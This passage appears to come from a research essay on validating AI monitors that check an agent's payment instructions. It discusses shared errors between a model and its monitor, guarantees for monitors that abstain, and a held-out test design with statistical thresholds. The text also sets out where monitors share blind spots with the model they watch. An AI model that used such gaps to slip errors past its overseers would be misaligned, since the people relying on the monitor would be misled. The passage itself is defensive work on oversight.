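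Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without labels by checking whether models contradict themselves. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also accept the opposite, they must share an error. Binding errors will often escape this check. If both models link invoice B to account 1 instead of account 2, each accepts the wrong pairing and rejects the right one, so neither contradicts itself. A trained detector of shared errors reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64–0.66 on new ones. None of these studies tested binding specifically, so the overlap in binding errors could be smaller or larger.

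Abstention has better theoretical support. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary changes requires either assumptions about structure or the option to abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) proves such a guarantee for classifiers that may abstain, given enough unlabeled examples of the new problems. According to the summary in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), the classifier errs on less than $2\epsilon^*$ of the new examples and rejects less than $\epsilon^*$ of the familiar ones, or under 2% and 1% respectively when $\epsilon^* = 1\%$.

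However, the guarantee doesn't limit how many new problems the monitor rejects. A monitor could meet it by abstaining on every reversed list, which is safe but leaves all of them to people. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies algorithms that may reject a whole new set of problems, but only if they detect a shift. The unlabeled examples are also essential, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes, and the first instruction of a new kind arrives without others like it. A monitor that pairs items by order would have no basis for abstaining on that instruction.

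Outside checks are the best alternative where a task allows them, because a program that compares account numbers is unlikely to share a language model's errors. But *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that such checks only move a blind spot, for example from a proof to the statement of the theorem. With payments, the program would miss a wrong account number entered in the form.

The objection is right that the target model need not bind variables systematically. But dissimilar errors and well-placed abstentions can also disappear on recombined problems, so an overseer has to test for both there.

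### A validation design

For the payment monitor, a program can generate instructions and record which account belongs to each invoice, so the labels don't depend on another model. This matters because Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate less accurate models by accepting wrong answers that the judges would also have given.

The developers build and tune the monitor on lists of up to four invoices. They keep four kinds of change out of that work entirely and test each separately:

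| Held-out change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | Familiar invoices and accounts in new pairs and in reverse order | Number of pairs, wording, length |
| Load | 8, 16 and 32 pairs | Total length, place of the relevant pair |
| Updates | A later line replaces an account or swaps two | Number of pairs, length |
| Distractors | An unused account with a similar number, close to the payment request | Pairs, updates, length |

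Testing each of the four changes separately shows which one caused a failure. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend matching length and position, because a longer list otherwise adds text and increases the distance to the question. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) similarly defines a model's capacity for rules only when every other kind of load is at its minimum. A fifth test should combine all four changes, since a monitor may handle each alone but fail when they occur together. A sixth uses new instructions of a familiar kind as a baseline.

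Each instruction appears with two payments, the correct one and one from the most plausible wrong account. The monitor passes only if it approves the first and flags the second, so it can't score well by flagging every payment. The instructions should require several payments. He et al. prove that if a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, the error rate on first steps can't exceed the error rate on whole tasks. Success on whole tasks is therefore evidence of success on first steps, but the reverse doesn't hold.

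The developers also collect the agent's own wrong payments in each test and report them separately, because planted errors alone are not enough. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in all six tests, the monitor has to catch 477 out of 477 errors in each. With 300 out of 300, each bound would hold at 95% confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one of the six was wrong could exceed 5%.

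For a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor, the developers should also take a sample of cases from every test, edit the binding that the monitor reads, and check that the payment changes to match. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest scoring separately whether a model retrieves the current value and whether it acts on that value. They also warn that the model with the higher half-way load isn't necessarily better when the requirement is stricter, so the developers should compare monitors at the reliability and load that the company needs.

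The developers fix the alarm threshold before the tests. If the monitor fails a test and they retrain it on the cases from that test, those cases become familiar, so the next test needs new ones. Once the monitor is in use, a simple program counts the pairs and updates in each instruction where it can, and sends anything outside the tested range to a person. If the largest tested instruction had 32 pairs, one with 40 goes to a person even when the monitor's confidence is high.
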